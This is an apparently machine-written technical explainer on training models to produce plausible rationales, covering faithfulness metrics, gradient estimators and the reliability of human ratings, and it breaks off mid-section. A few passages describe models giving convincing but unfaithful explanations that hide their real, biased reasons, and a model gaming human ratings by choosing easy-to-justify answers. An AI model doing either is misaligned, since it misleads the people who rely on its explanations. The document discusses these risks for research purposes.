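# Training Models to Give Plausible Rationales: Differentiable Objectives and the Problem of Human Supervision

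## What is a rationale, and when is it plausible?

In machine learning, a rationale is the reason a model gives for one of its answers. Most of the research concerns text. A model might label a film review as positive or negative, and then either mark the words it based the label on or add a sentence explaining it. Rationales matter most when someone has to decide whether to act on the answer. For example, a fact-checker who gets only the word "false" from a model has little basis for that decision.

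Researchers who train models to give rationales usually want those rationales to be plausible, meaning that people find them convincing. Plausibility is hard to train for because training improves a number computed from the model, and whether a rationale is convincing depends on its readers. Much of the work in this area is therefore devoted to finding a computable substitute for readers' judgments and learning where it fails.

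One short review is enough to introduce the machinery:

> The plot drags but the acting is superb.

The correct label is positive. The model that assigns the label is called the *task model*, and for this review it outputs one probability for positive and one for negative. Developers train it on many labelled reviews using a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6, the loss on this review is about 0.51; at 0.9 it is about 0.11.

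*Gradient descent* is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), the training program calculates the slope of the loss, or how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. It then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

### Marked words and written sentences

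An *extractive rationale* is a selection of words or sentences from the input. For the review it might be {acting, superb}. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), an early version for neural models, trains two components together. One selects words, and the other predicts from those words alone. The selection must be short and sufficient for the prediction. The training data don't mark which words to select, so the system learns this from the labels. Many later systems give every word an importance score and keep only the highest-scoring words. Keeping the top 25 per cent of this eight-word review leaves two words. The *extractor* is whatever selects the words, whether a trained model or a fixed formula.

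A *free-text rationale* is one that the model writes in its own sentences, such as "Superb acting makes up for a slow plot." It can include ideas that the input lacks, here that good acting compensates for bad pacing. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) consider free text useful for reasoning tasks for this reason. They also consider it generally more readable than words marked in the input.

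Those datasets contain *gold rationales*, which people marked or wrote. The gold rationale for the example is {acting, superb}. Annotators normally justify the correct label, which may differ from the one a model predicts. This is harmless when the model is right, but if the task model classifies the review as negative, {acting, superb} does not support its answer, and a reader would more readily accept {plot, drags}.

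In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) prefer "highlight" to "rationale" as the term for marked words, because "rationalization" suggests a human intent behind the selection that the model may not have.

### Convincing, accurate, or both

Much later work relies on the definitions in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022), a framework for training extractors, adds *task performance*, which is how well the task model still does its original job once developers also train it to explain itself.

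A rationale can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional case in which a reviewer is interested in a film about the history of Iran and "disappointed" only that it is so short. The model wrongly classifies the review as negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. People avoid giving a reason like that, so an extractor trained on human rationales selects "disappointed" instead. This makes the error look like an ordinary misreading of one word and hides the prejudice that caused it.

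Some systems select words first and then predict from them. The selected words are provably the predictor's only input, and researchers had accepted this as faithfulness. But the selector could mark a word near the start of every positive review and a word near the end of every negative one, and the predictor could infer the label from the position. To check whether real systems leave room for this, Jacovi and Goldberg gave a separate classifier only the pattern of selected positions, not the words. For the 2016 method on IMDB film reviews, the classifier scored 69 per cent, against 50 for guessing. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the pattern, but nothing in the training prevented it. The same method also made about 22 per cent more errors on IMDB than a comparable model that had the whole review.

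People can't reliably judge whether a rationale is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge this, they wouldn't need the explanation. Human judgement therefore measures plausibility, and treating it as evidence of faithfulness can cause serious harm. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

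The distinction matters more with modern language models because they write fluent reasons so easily. The position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts plausible rationales only as evidence that a model can generate rationales. It cites psychology experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

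### Testing faithfulness by deletion

If people can't judge faithfulness, something else has to. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, delete words and watch the task model's probability for the label it originally predicted. Two quantities come out of this:

- **Comprehensiveness** = probability with the full input − probability with the rationale removed. A high value is good, because taking away the words that mattered should make the model less confident.
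- **Sufficiency** = probability with the full input − probability with the rationale alone. Here a low value is good, because the words that mattered should be enough by themselves.

Consider two task models that both call the review positive and both come with the rationale {acting, superb}. The numbers are invented.

| Probability of "positive" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.90 | 0.90 |
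| Review without "acting" and "superb" | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| "acting" and "superb" alone | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Sufficiency | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Model A depends on the two words, while Model B hardly depends on them and may have learned instead that reviewers who follow a complaint with "but" usually recommend the film. A reader would find the rationale equally convincing in both cases, because the reader sees the same label and the same two words.

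Computing either quantity requires deciding how many words to delete. When an extractor gives importance scores, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the results. Deletion can also leave text that nobody would write, such as "The plot drags but the is", and a model's probability may shift simply because the input is strange. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), lists this among the reasons to treat such tests as diagnostics of one kind of dependence. The tests still have a large practical advantage for training because a computer can run them without human input.

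### Scoring plausibility by overlap

The most direct way to measure plausibility is to show people the rationales and ask how plausible they are. An easier and more common method is to measure how closely the extractor's words match a gold rationale. Suppose the extractor picks {superb, drags} and the gold rationale is {acting, superb}. *Precision* is the fraction of the extractor's words that are in the gold rationale, which is 0.5 here. *Recall* is the fraction of the gold words that the extractor picked, which is also 0.5. *Token F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.5 in this example.

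ERASER also compares stretches of text. It divides the number of words that an extracted stretch and a gold stretch share by the number they cover together, and counts a match if the result is above one half. The F1 score over these matches is called *IOU F1* (for "intersection over union"). For extractors that output importance scores, ERASER uses the *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC). The curve is drawn by gradually lowering a cut-off on the scores and recording precision and recall at each point. The area under it is largest when every gold word scores higher than every non-gold word.

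These measures don't always rank rationales as a reader would. Suppose an extractor picks the unbroken phrase "the acting is superb". Most people would surely prefer it to {superb, drags}, half of which supports the opposite label. The phrase also has the higher token F1, about 0.67. But its IOU F1 is zero, because it has four words and each gold stretch has one, so the overlap is only a quarter each time, too low to count as a match. {superb, drags} has a higher IOU F1, 0.5, because "superb" matches a gold stretch exactly.

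These measures are still standard. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses them for hate speech detection, but notes that token F1 and IOU F1 ignore degrees of importance, depend on fixed thresholds and don't recognize when different words mean the same thing. If a longer review called the acting "superb" in one place and "magnificent" in another, and an annotator marked only "superb", an extractor that picked "magnificent" would get no credit. And because the gold rationale is for the correct label, an extractor that faithfully reports {plot, drags} for a wrong answer of "negative" also scores zero.

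Agreement with gold rationales is also weak evidence of faithfulness, as ERASER's results on film reviews illustrate. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the input words for one task model. Attention weights, which the model computes internally as it combines information from different words, reached an AUPRC of 0.417. LIME, which fits a simple model to the task model's answers on altered copies of the input, reached 0.280, hardly better than random scores at 0.259. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 to attention's 0.129. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME was ahead on both measures. The two properties therefore don't always trade off, but neither can be inferred from the other.

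Free-text rationales are even harder to match against a gold rationale, because two good explanations may share hardly any words. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) used human raters in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, reasoning that automatic measures often correlate poorly with human judgements of quality.

### Different things called "plausible"

So far plausibility has meant one thing, but the literature uses the word more loosely. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, ties it to agreement with human knowledge and expectations. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a scheme for grading explanations, applies it to the evidence inside an explanation. For training, three uses matter, and they can give different verdicts on the same sentence. Suppose that the task model gets the review wrong and answers "negative".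 A sensible reader would probably judge as follows:

| Rationale | Convincing reason for the model's answer, "negative"? | Sensible on its own? | Acceptable reason for the correct label, "positive"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slow plot makes a film tedious. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Superb acting can carry a slow film. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cinemas show films. | No | Yes | No |

Chan and colleagues define plausibility as how convincingly the rationale explains *this model's* prediction, as judged by humans. Supervising it properly means showing people the input, the model's current answer and the rationale together. The answers change as the model trains, so earlier judgements go out of date, and people would ideally keep giving feedback throughout. Chan and colleagues consider this impractical and use gold rationales instead. They accept that this supervision may be noisy when the model's answer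 differs from the correct one, but expect the problem to shrink as the model learns to answer correctly.

*Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) presents MaRio, a method for training small models to write rationales, and calls a rationale plausible if it makes sense on its own. "Cows can fly" is implausible in this sense whatever the question was. Supervision requires a set of statements labeled for whether they make sense, which people can assemble once, without reference to any task model. The drawback is that a plausible rationale may explain nothing, like "Cinemas show films" in the last row of the table. MaRio uses a separate score for whether the rationale supports the correct answer, so plausibility alone was never meant to make a good explanation.

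Wiegreffe and colleagues test plausibility by asking raters whether an explanation is acceptable, yes or no, given the question and its correct label. They showed the correct label because, in pilot studies, they had found it hard to avoid bias against explanations when they disagreed with the predicted label. This suggests that a rating of a rationale is partly a rating of the answer. It is unclear what else affects the rating, because acceptability correlated only weakly with every attribute they measured: 0.31 with grammar, 0.22 with support for the label, 0.17 with factual accuracy and 0.05 with new information, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking. A developer who wants acceptability in this sense has to collect yes/no ratings, since a checklist of simpler qualities won't reproduce them. Such ratings don't go out of date when the task model's answers change, but they cover only rationales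 for correct labels, so they don't show what a convincing rationale for a wrong answer would look like.

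## Why can human judgement not be used directly as a training loss?

If readers could rate any rationale instantly and for free, training for plausibility would have an obvious goal. Let H(input, answer, rationale) be the average rating that people give a rationale when they see it next to the input and the task model's answer. For the film review, H(review, "positive", {acting, superb}) might be 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and H(review, "positive", {plot, drags}) might be 1.3. The ideal objective is then:

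> maximise the average of H(input, model's answer, rationale) over many inputs

Developers would have to combine this with the ordinary task loss, because a model trained on H alone could raise its ratings by switching to whichever answer is easiest to justify.

Gradient descent can't use the objective in this form, because H has no formula and its value depends on an answer that changes as the model trains. Even with a perfect formula for H, the objective would not be differentiable with respect to the selection of words, because each word is either selected or not.

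### A rating has no formula

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are much easier to train on because the task model calculates the probabilities used in both from its parameters, in a long series of mostly smooth steps. *Backpropagation*, the standard algorithm for finding slopes, works backwards through those steps to find how much each parameter contributed.

Chan and colleagues therefore turn both measures into losses. For comprehensiveness, they measure how much the cross-entropy rises when the rationale is removed from the input. They stop rewarding the model once this rise reaches a set margin, because otherwise the loss could fall without limit. In the invented deletion example, removing the rationale lowers Model A's probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.25. Its cross-entropy rises by about 1.28, so with a margin of 1 its loss is zero. Model B's probability only drops to 0.87, a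 rise in cross-entropy of about 0.03, which leaves a loss of 0.97.

A reader calculates H in their head, and the developer sees only the resulting rating. The developer could try to estimate the slope by nudging one parameter, collecting new ratings and checking whether they changed. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, consider this kind of method hopelessly inefficient even when a computer does the scoring, because every parameter needs its own trial. The small language model that Ramnath and colleagues train has 0.7 billion parameters, so a single training step would take 0.7 billion rounds of ratings.

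### The answer changes during training

H also depends on the task model's current answer, so ratings go out of date as the model trains. Gold rationales stay fixed, but they justify the correct label. While the model still predicts that the review is negative, training on {acting, superb} pushes the extractor towards words that contradict the model's answer. Chan and colleagues make a similar compromise by computing their faithfulness losses for the correct label, because the predicted label changes during training and would make training unstable.

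Their user study shows this mismatch. Five annotators read 50 film-review sentences with highlighted words and guessed which label the model had predicted. The highlights from A2R+P, a system that selects words, predicts from them, and also trains on gold rationales, matched the gold rationales well. Yet annotators guessed its label only 41.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 83.6 per cent for the best version of UNIREX. A2R+P had often predicted the wrong label while highlighting the words for the right one. The annotators were also more confident with its highlights than with those of any other trained system in the study.

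How much this matters depends on how often the task model is wrong. UNIREX's models label about 94 per cent of these sentences correctly, so gold rationales mislead the extractor on perhaps 6 in 100. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the best model that Ramnath and colleagues trained answers only 65 per cent correctly. One of their rewards is the increase in the probability of the *correct* answer when a helper model reads the rationale as well as the question. A rationale that clearly states the model's reason for a wrong answer therefore tends to score badly. Their model writes the rationale before it answers, and they hope that a good rationale will lead it to the right answer, so the reward makes sense for improving accuracy. But it does not measure how well the rationale explains the model's actual answer, and readers most need to see the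 real reason when that answer is wrong.

### Choosing words blocks the gradient

Suppose someone did find a formula for H. An extractor gives "acting" an importance score of 0.9, "superb" 0.8 and "drags" 0.6, and keeps the top two words. If training raises the score of "drags" to 0.7, the extractor still selects {acting, superb} and the rating stays the same. Once the score passes 0.8, "drags" replaces "superb" and the rating drops sharply. Because the rating changes only at such jumps, its slope is zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent no information about how to adjust the scores.

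This problem also affects computed scores. Comprehensiveness depends on which words the extractor selects, so in UNIREX its gradient reaches the task model but not the extractor's scores. Chan and colleagues partly work around this by having the task model and extractor share a text encoder.

A common approach is to make the selection random. The extractor gives each word a probability, and the program keeps the word with that probability. The *average* rating then changes smoothly with the probabilities. If the probability of keeping "superb" goes from 0.50 to 0.51, readers see the word slightly more often and the average rises slightly. Calculating this average exactly would mean rating every possible selection. The eight-word review has 256 possible selections, while the beer reviews in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* average about 145 words, and a review of that length has more than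 10^43.

### Learning from ratings without a slope

The *score-function estimator*, better known as REINFORCE, estimates the slope of the average rating from a few random selections. Take one input and one answer, and let p(r) be the probability that the extractor selects rationale r. The average rating is:

> average rating = sum over all r of p(r) × H(r)

People's opinion of a particular rationale doesn't depend on how likely the extractor was to select it. When the extractor's parameters change, only p(r) changes:

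> slope of average rating = sum over all r of H(r) × slope of p(r)

The slope of log p(r) is the slope of p(r) divided by p(r). The slope of p(r) is therefore p(r) × slope of log p(r), and substituting this gives:

> slope of average rating = sum over all r of p(r) × H(r) × slope of log p(r)

The right-hand side is an average over the extractor's random selections, so we can estimate it by sampling. The program draws a rationale, obtains a rating for it, and multiplies the rating by the slope of log p(r), which backpropagation can calculate. This calculation uses the value of H but not its slope.

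In the smallest possible example, an extractor keeps one word, "superb", with probability p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−a), where a is an adjustable number. The reward is 1 if the extractor keeps the word and 0 if it doesn't, so the average reward is p. Its slope with respect to a is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at a = 0, where p is 0.5. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove that (h − p) × reward gives the right slope on average, where h is 1 if the word is kept and 0 if it is dropped.

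| Draw | Reward | Estimate | Estimate with a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Dropped | 0 | −0.5 × 0 = 0 | −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The draws in the third column average to the true slope, but no single draw equals it. The last column shows the result after subtracting a *baseline* from the reward. This doesn't change the average, because h − p averages zero, and in this example it removes all the variance.

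Real rationales involve decisions about more than one word, which makes the estimates noisy. Suppose the extractor also decides, again with probability 0.5, whether to keep "the", and readers don't care whether it does. The true slope for "the" is zero. But the reward is for the whole selection, so with the same baseline the estimate for "the" is +0.25 or −0.25 at random, as large as the real signal for "superb". Averaging over 100 draws would reduce the typical error to 0.025, a tenth of that signal. If people supplied the rewards, they would have to give 100 ratings for one review at one setting of the parameters.

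The noise gets worse with longer texts. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) notes that the estimator's variance grows in proportion to the number of random choices. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) attributes the high variance in rationale extraction to the huge number of possible selections, which are hard to explore efficiently.

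REINFORCE can still work well when scores are easy to obtain. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* applies it to a loss that a computer calculates. The loss is the prediction error plus a penalty for each selected word and another for each switch between selected and unselected text, which favours whole phrases. The paper tests this method on reviews that rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. Of the words the system selected to explain the appearance rating, 96.3 per cent came from sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 80.6 per cent when the words with the highest attention weights were selected.

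### Softening the choice

REINFORCE uses only the overall score of each selection. If the scorer is a neural network, backpropagation can also compute how the score would change if a word were slightly more present. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) calls methods that use this information *pathwise*. They require an extractor that can partially include a word.

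*Gumbel-softmax*, the method that Jang and colleagues introduce, does this with a "temperature". A program can choose at random between "keep" and "drop" by adding a random number to the logarithm of each option's probability and taking the option with the higher total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each option wins with exactly the right probability. Picking the higher total is still an abrupt choice, so Gumbel-softmax gives each option a share instead:

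> share of an option = exp(its total ÷ temperature) ÷ sum of exp(total ÷ temperature) over all options

Suppose "keep" and "drop" are equally likely and their random numbers are 1.0 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the share of "keep" is 0.69, and the program multiplies the numbers representing "superb" by 0.69 before passing them to the predictor. At a temperature of 0.1 the share is 0.9997, almost a full selection, and at 10 it is 0.52. Lower temperatures imitate real selections more closely but make the gradients noisier. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it gradually. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) uses the technique in a rationale extractor to make training converge quickly and stably.

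A word at 69 per cent strength is awkward in a rationale because it is neither included nor excluded. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) uses a distribution called *HardKuma*, which can produce exact zeros and ones while still allowing gradients. It starts with a random number between 0 and 1, stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and then sets everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1. With the paper's example settings, about 16 per cent of draws are exactly 0, about 21 per cent are exactly 1, and the rest fall in between. The probability of an exact zero has a simple formula, so the expected number of selected words does too. The model can therefore be trained to select a chosen amount of text, such as 7 per cent of each review.

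Bastings and colleagues compared this with their own version of the REINFORCE system on the same beer reviews, with both methods selecting the same share of words. Precision is again the percentage of selected words that lie in the marked sentences.

| Aspect of the beer | Words selected | Precision, REINFORCE | Precision, HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 13% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1% | 96.8% |
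| Palate | 7% | 80.5% | 89.8% |

HardKuma also predicted more accurately from its selections than REINFORCE. On film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, it reached 45.84 per cent accuracy using about 40 per cent of the text, compared with 42.22 per cent for REINFORCE and 47.4 per cent for a model that read everything. The extra information from inside the predictor seems to help considerably.

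*Straight-through* gradients are a cruder alternative. The extractor makes a real keep-or-drop choice in the forward pass, and backpropagation then treats that choice as smooth. In the one-word example, backpropagation multiplies the slope of the reward with respect to h by the slope of p, which is 0.25. If the reward formula is h, this gives the correct answer. If the formula is h³, the rewards for keeping and dropping are still 1 and 0, so the true slope is still 0.25. But the slope of h³ is 3 at h = 1 and 0 at h = 0, so the straight-through estimate averages 0.375. The error arises because these slopes depend on how the formula behaves between 0 and 1, at values h never takes.

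Results with straight-through gradients are mixed. Jang and colleagues tested several estimators on images of handwritten digits, using networks with random on/off units. When the task was to complete a half-hidden digit, the loss was 72.0 with REINFORCE, 58.9 with straight-through and 58.5 with Gumbel-softmax. When the task was to model whole digits, straight-through did worst of the three, with a loss of 116.0, compared with 112.2 for REINFORCE and 105.0 for Gumbel-softmax. *MuProp* (2015) reports that straight-through works well in practice despite its bias, but that an unbiased estimator did significantly better on certain tasks. Straight-through is still widely used. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), test accuracy stayed below roughly 93 per cent when the simplest version of straight-through was used in a network's hidden layer,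 but could exceed 98 per cent with a different estimator in that layer.

Gumbel-softmax, HardKuma and straight-through gradients all need the slope of the score with respect to how strongly each word is present, which a human reader can't provide. A reader can rate a rationale with or without the word "superb", but can't say how much better it would be with 1 per cent more of the word. These methods are therefore useful only when a network does the scoring, whether it is the predictor or a reward model trained to imitate people.

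### Scoring every sentence

Random sampling is unnecessary if there are few enough candidates to try them all. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, restrict the rationale to one sentence, so a document with ten sentences has ten candidates. They add an eleventh, empty candidate because some questions don't need the document. The model answers the question using each candidate separately, which gives one loss and one confidence score per candidate. A softmax turns the confidence scores into weights that add up to 1, and training minimises the weighted sum of the losses.

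In one example, the model has to check the claim that Joan Crawford married four times. Suppose it has two candidate sentences for its rationale. "Crawford married four times" gives a loss of 0.1, and a sentence about her withdrawal from public life gives 0.7. With equal weights, the weighted total is 0.40. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.16. The total changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can shift weight to the useful sentence. After training, the model takes the sentence with the highest weight as its rationale and answers from that sentence alone.

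On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, this reached an accuracy of 90.1 per cent without any gold rationales, close to the 90.2 of an ordinary model that read the whole document. About 80 per cent of the sentences it selected were gold rationales. On film reviews it failed, reaching 60.6 per cent against the ordinary model's 90.1. Glockner and colleagues put this down partly to the small training set and long documents, but mainly to the fact that a review often discusses both good and bad points, so single sentences from the same text support opposite labels. The running example would have the same problem if it were two sentences, "The plot drags" and "The acting is superb".

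The loss rewards sentences that help the model reach the correct label. In fact-checking, these happen to be mostly the sentences people would choose, so the success on FEVER also doesn't fully show that the model has learned to give plausible rationales.

### Free-text rationales

A language model writes a rationale one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of thousands, so there are far too many possible rationales to try them all. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quark* that a scorer which judges only finished texts gives no token-by-token feedback, so the score cannot be backpropagated directly to the model.

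REINFORCE still applies to a whole rationale. The logarithm of the rationale's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the program can let the model write the full rationale, obtain one rating, and use it to adjust the probability of every token. Researchers call this a *policy gradient*, because in reinforcement learning the "policy" is the model that makes the choices. However, if readers rate "Superb acting makes up for a slow plot" highly, the rating does not directly identify which of the eight words earned it.

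A language model under this kind of training can also drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers usually discourage this with a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the form that Lu and colleagues describe, it adjusts the reward as follows:

> adjusted reward = reward − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the original model)

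The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a rationale is rated 0.9, β is 0.1, and the new model is 20 times as likely to write it as the original was. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is about 0.3 and the adjusted reward is about 0.6. A rationale that the original model would almost never have written needs a very high rating to be worth learning.

Such training usually uses PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which also limits how much each update can change the model. Lu and colleagues consider these methods sensitive to noisy rewards, and note that the extra models needed to stabilise them often double the number of parameters to train.

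*Quark* is an alternative that avoids policy gradients. The current model writes many texts, a scorer rates them, and the program sorts them by score into, say, five equal groups. The program then puts a marker for each text's group in front of the model's input and trains the model to reproduce the text, using the ordinary next-token prediction loss and a KL penalty. This teaches the model what texts in each group look like, so the developers can give it the best group's marker to get good texts, including the new texts for the next round.

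Lu and colleagues tested this on toxic language, scoring the text with Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity detector. They used prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and sampled 25 continuations per prompt from each model. The original model, GPT-2, produced at least one toxic continuation for 52 per cent of prompts. PPO reduced this to 4.4 per cent and Quark to 3.5 per cent. Quark's text was also slightly more fluent than PPO's by an automatic measure.

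Sorting could suit human ratings, since raters may agree on which of two rationales is better even if one rater usually gives higher marks. A drawback is that the best fifth of a bad batch still gets the top marker. Ramnath and colleagues use Quark to train models to write rationales, but a trained model, rather than people, scores each rationale's plausibility.

### The cost of asking people

REINFORCE and Quark both accept bare ratings, so the missing gradient of H doesn't rule out training on human judgement. The number of ratings usually does. Take a modest training run with 10,000 inputs, which the model goes through 10 times, writing a new rationale for each input every time. If five people rate each rationale:

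> 10,000 × 10 × 5 = 500,000 judgements

At 30 seconds each, this takes about 4,170 hours, or two people working full-time for a year. At $20 an hour, which is what Ramnath and colleagues paid their annotators, it costs about $83,000 for only one rationale per input in each pass. With 100 draws per input, as in the example with "the", it would cost over $8 million. The raters would also have to work while the model trains, because it can't generate its next batch until it has learned from the last one.

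Collecting all the ratings in advance would remove the waiting but still take a lot of human work. If a rationale is always one sentence out of ten and there are two possible labels, people could rate all 20 combinations for each document, and the ratings would remain valid whichever label the model predicted. With 10,000 documents and five raters, this would require a million judgements. Free-text rationales have too many possible combinations to list.

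Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used people directly in the search for an understandable model, but had to use them sparingly. They first trained 500 decision trees for each dataset without human help, varying the settings and discarding trees that weren't accurate enough. People then took a quiz on one tree at a time, working out what it would predict, and the tree scored better if they answered faster. After each quiz, a statistical model estimated the scores of the untested trees and chose the next one to try. The search ran for only 10 rounds on each of two datasets. Response times fell over the rounds to about the same level as for the trees that were simplest by standard measures.

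Even this small search needed carefully chosen participants. In a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, people differed so much from one another that the method wasn't cost-effective, so the final experiments used machine learning researchers. The search also selects among finished models, which is far less demanding than supervising millions of small changes to one model.

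Lage and colleagues nevertheless found a good reason to collect some human judgements. Their search favoured trees with few branches and short paths for one dataset and trees with few input features for the other, so no single measure of simplicity would have suited both. In simulations that used one such measure in place of the human score, calculating the right measure on a small sample of examples could identify better models than calculating the wrong one accurately.

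## How reliable and how costly is human supervision of rationales?

People can't rate every rationale while a model trains, so developers usually collect human data once and reuse it. They pay people to write or mark gold rationales, or to judge rationales a model has produced. Training passes any faults in this data on to the model.

### Crowd-written explanations

Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, produced more than 70 per cent of the existing datasets of free-text explanations. Some of their work is poor. CoS-E is a dataset of explanations for the answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reports that 119 of the 1,221 items in CoS-E's development set have the same explanation, "Rivers flow trough [sic] valleys", which seemed valid for only one of them.

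Wiegreffe and colleagues compared crowd-written explanations with ones generated by the version of GPT-3 available in summer 2021. They took 250 items each from CoS-E, e-SNLI and ECQA. ECQA is a later set of explanations for CommonsenseQA that also covers why the other options are wrong. For each item, three crowdworkers saw the question, the correct answer and two explanations, and chose the better explanation. GPT-3's prompt contained up to 24 worked examples, with explanations either taken from the dataset or written by the researchers.

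| Dataset | Who wrote the examples in the prompt | Preferred the crowd's | Tie | Preferred GPT-3's | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowd | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 0.5 |
| CoS-E | Researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% | 0.5 |
| ECQA | Crowd | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% | 0.2 |
| ECQA | Researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 0.4 |
| e-SNLI | Crowd | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% | 0.3 |
| e-SNLI | Researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% | 0.2 |

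The researchers replaced only 115 crowd-written explanations with the same number of their own, so the improvement came from better writing rather than more explanations. When its prompt contained CoS-E explanations, GPT-3 even copied the sentence about rivers.

The set-up probably favoured GPT-3's explanations over ECQA's. Raters saw only the correct answer, so ECQA's remarks about the other options may have looked pointless. Wiegreffe and colleagues hid those options and told raters to treat the given answer as correct, to limit bias from raters who disagreed with it. GPT-3 also received the correct answer before explaining it. Without that help, it answered only 50.8 per cent of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, yet raters found its explanations just as acceptable for the questions it got wrong. Their approval is therefore no evidence that GPT-3 would have chosen that answer itself, or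 chosen it for the reason it gave.

GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so these results are mainly evidence about the quality of the crowd's work. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* notes that people have also judged language models' explanations stronger than crowdworkers' in some social science tasks.

### Measuring agreement

The last column of the table is *Krippendorff's alpha*, which measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

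> alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In another part of their study, Wiegreffe and colleagues collected three yes/no votes on whether each of 4,500 GPT-3 explanations for CommonsenseQA was acceptable:

| "Yes" votes out of three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of explanations | 932 | 1,078 | 1,194 | 1,296 |

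The raters split on 2,272 of the 4,500 explanations. In a split vote, two of the three pairs of raters disagree, so the observed disagreement is 2,272 ÷ 4,500 × 2/3, or about 0.337. About 54.5 per cent of all votes were "yes", so two votes picked at random would differ with a probability of 2 × 0.545 × 0.455, or about 0.496. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.337 ÷ 0.496, or about 0.32. The raters were unanimous about half the time, compared with about a quarter if they had voted at random.

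Alpha can be low even when raters mostly agree. Raters judged nearly all of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations grammatical, yet alpha for grammar was −0.01. So little disagreement was expected by chance that a few dissenting votes were enough to bring alpha down to about zero. *VisExMEM* (2026), which evaluates explanations of how well images and texts match, therefore reports two figures. Its three annotators had a weighted kappa, another chance-corrected measure, of 0.59, and 89.5 per cent of paired ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale.

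Noisy ratings can also make it hard to tell what readers value. The correlation of only 0.05 between acceptability and new information, for example, is weak evidence that readers don't care about new information, because Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters hardly agreed on which explanations contained it. Alpha for that question ranged from −0.14 to 0.42 across the five sets of explanations, and answers this noisy can't correlate strongly with any other rating.

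Human judgments can be much more reliable when the questions are narrow. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, crowdworkers judged whether a rationale supplied background knowledge and whether it leaked the answer. They agreed with the researchers on 92 of 100 items.

### Noise and real disagreement

Raters may disagree because they are careless or because they hold different views. If they share a view and differ only through random error, more raters will fix the problem. A standard result, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability of an average over k raters when the agreement between single raters is r:

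> reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

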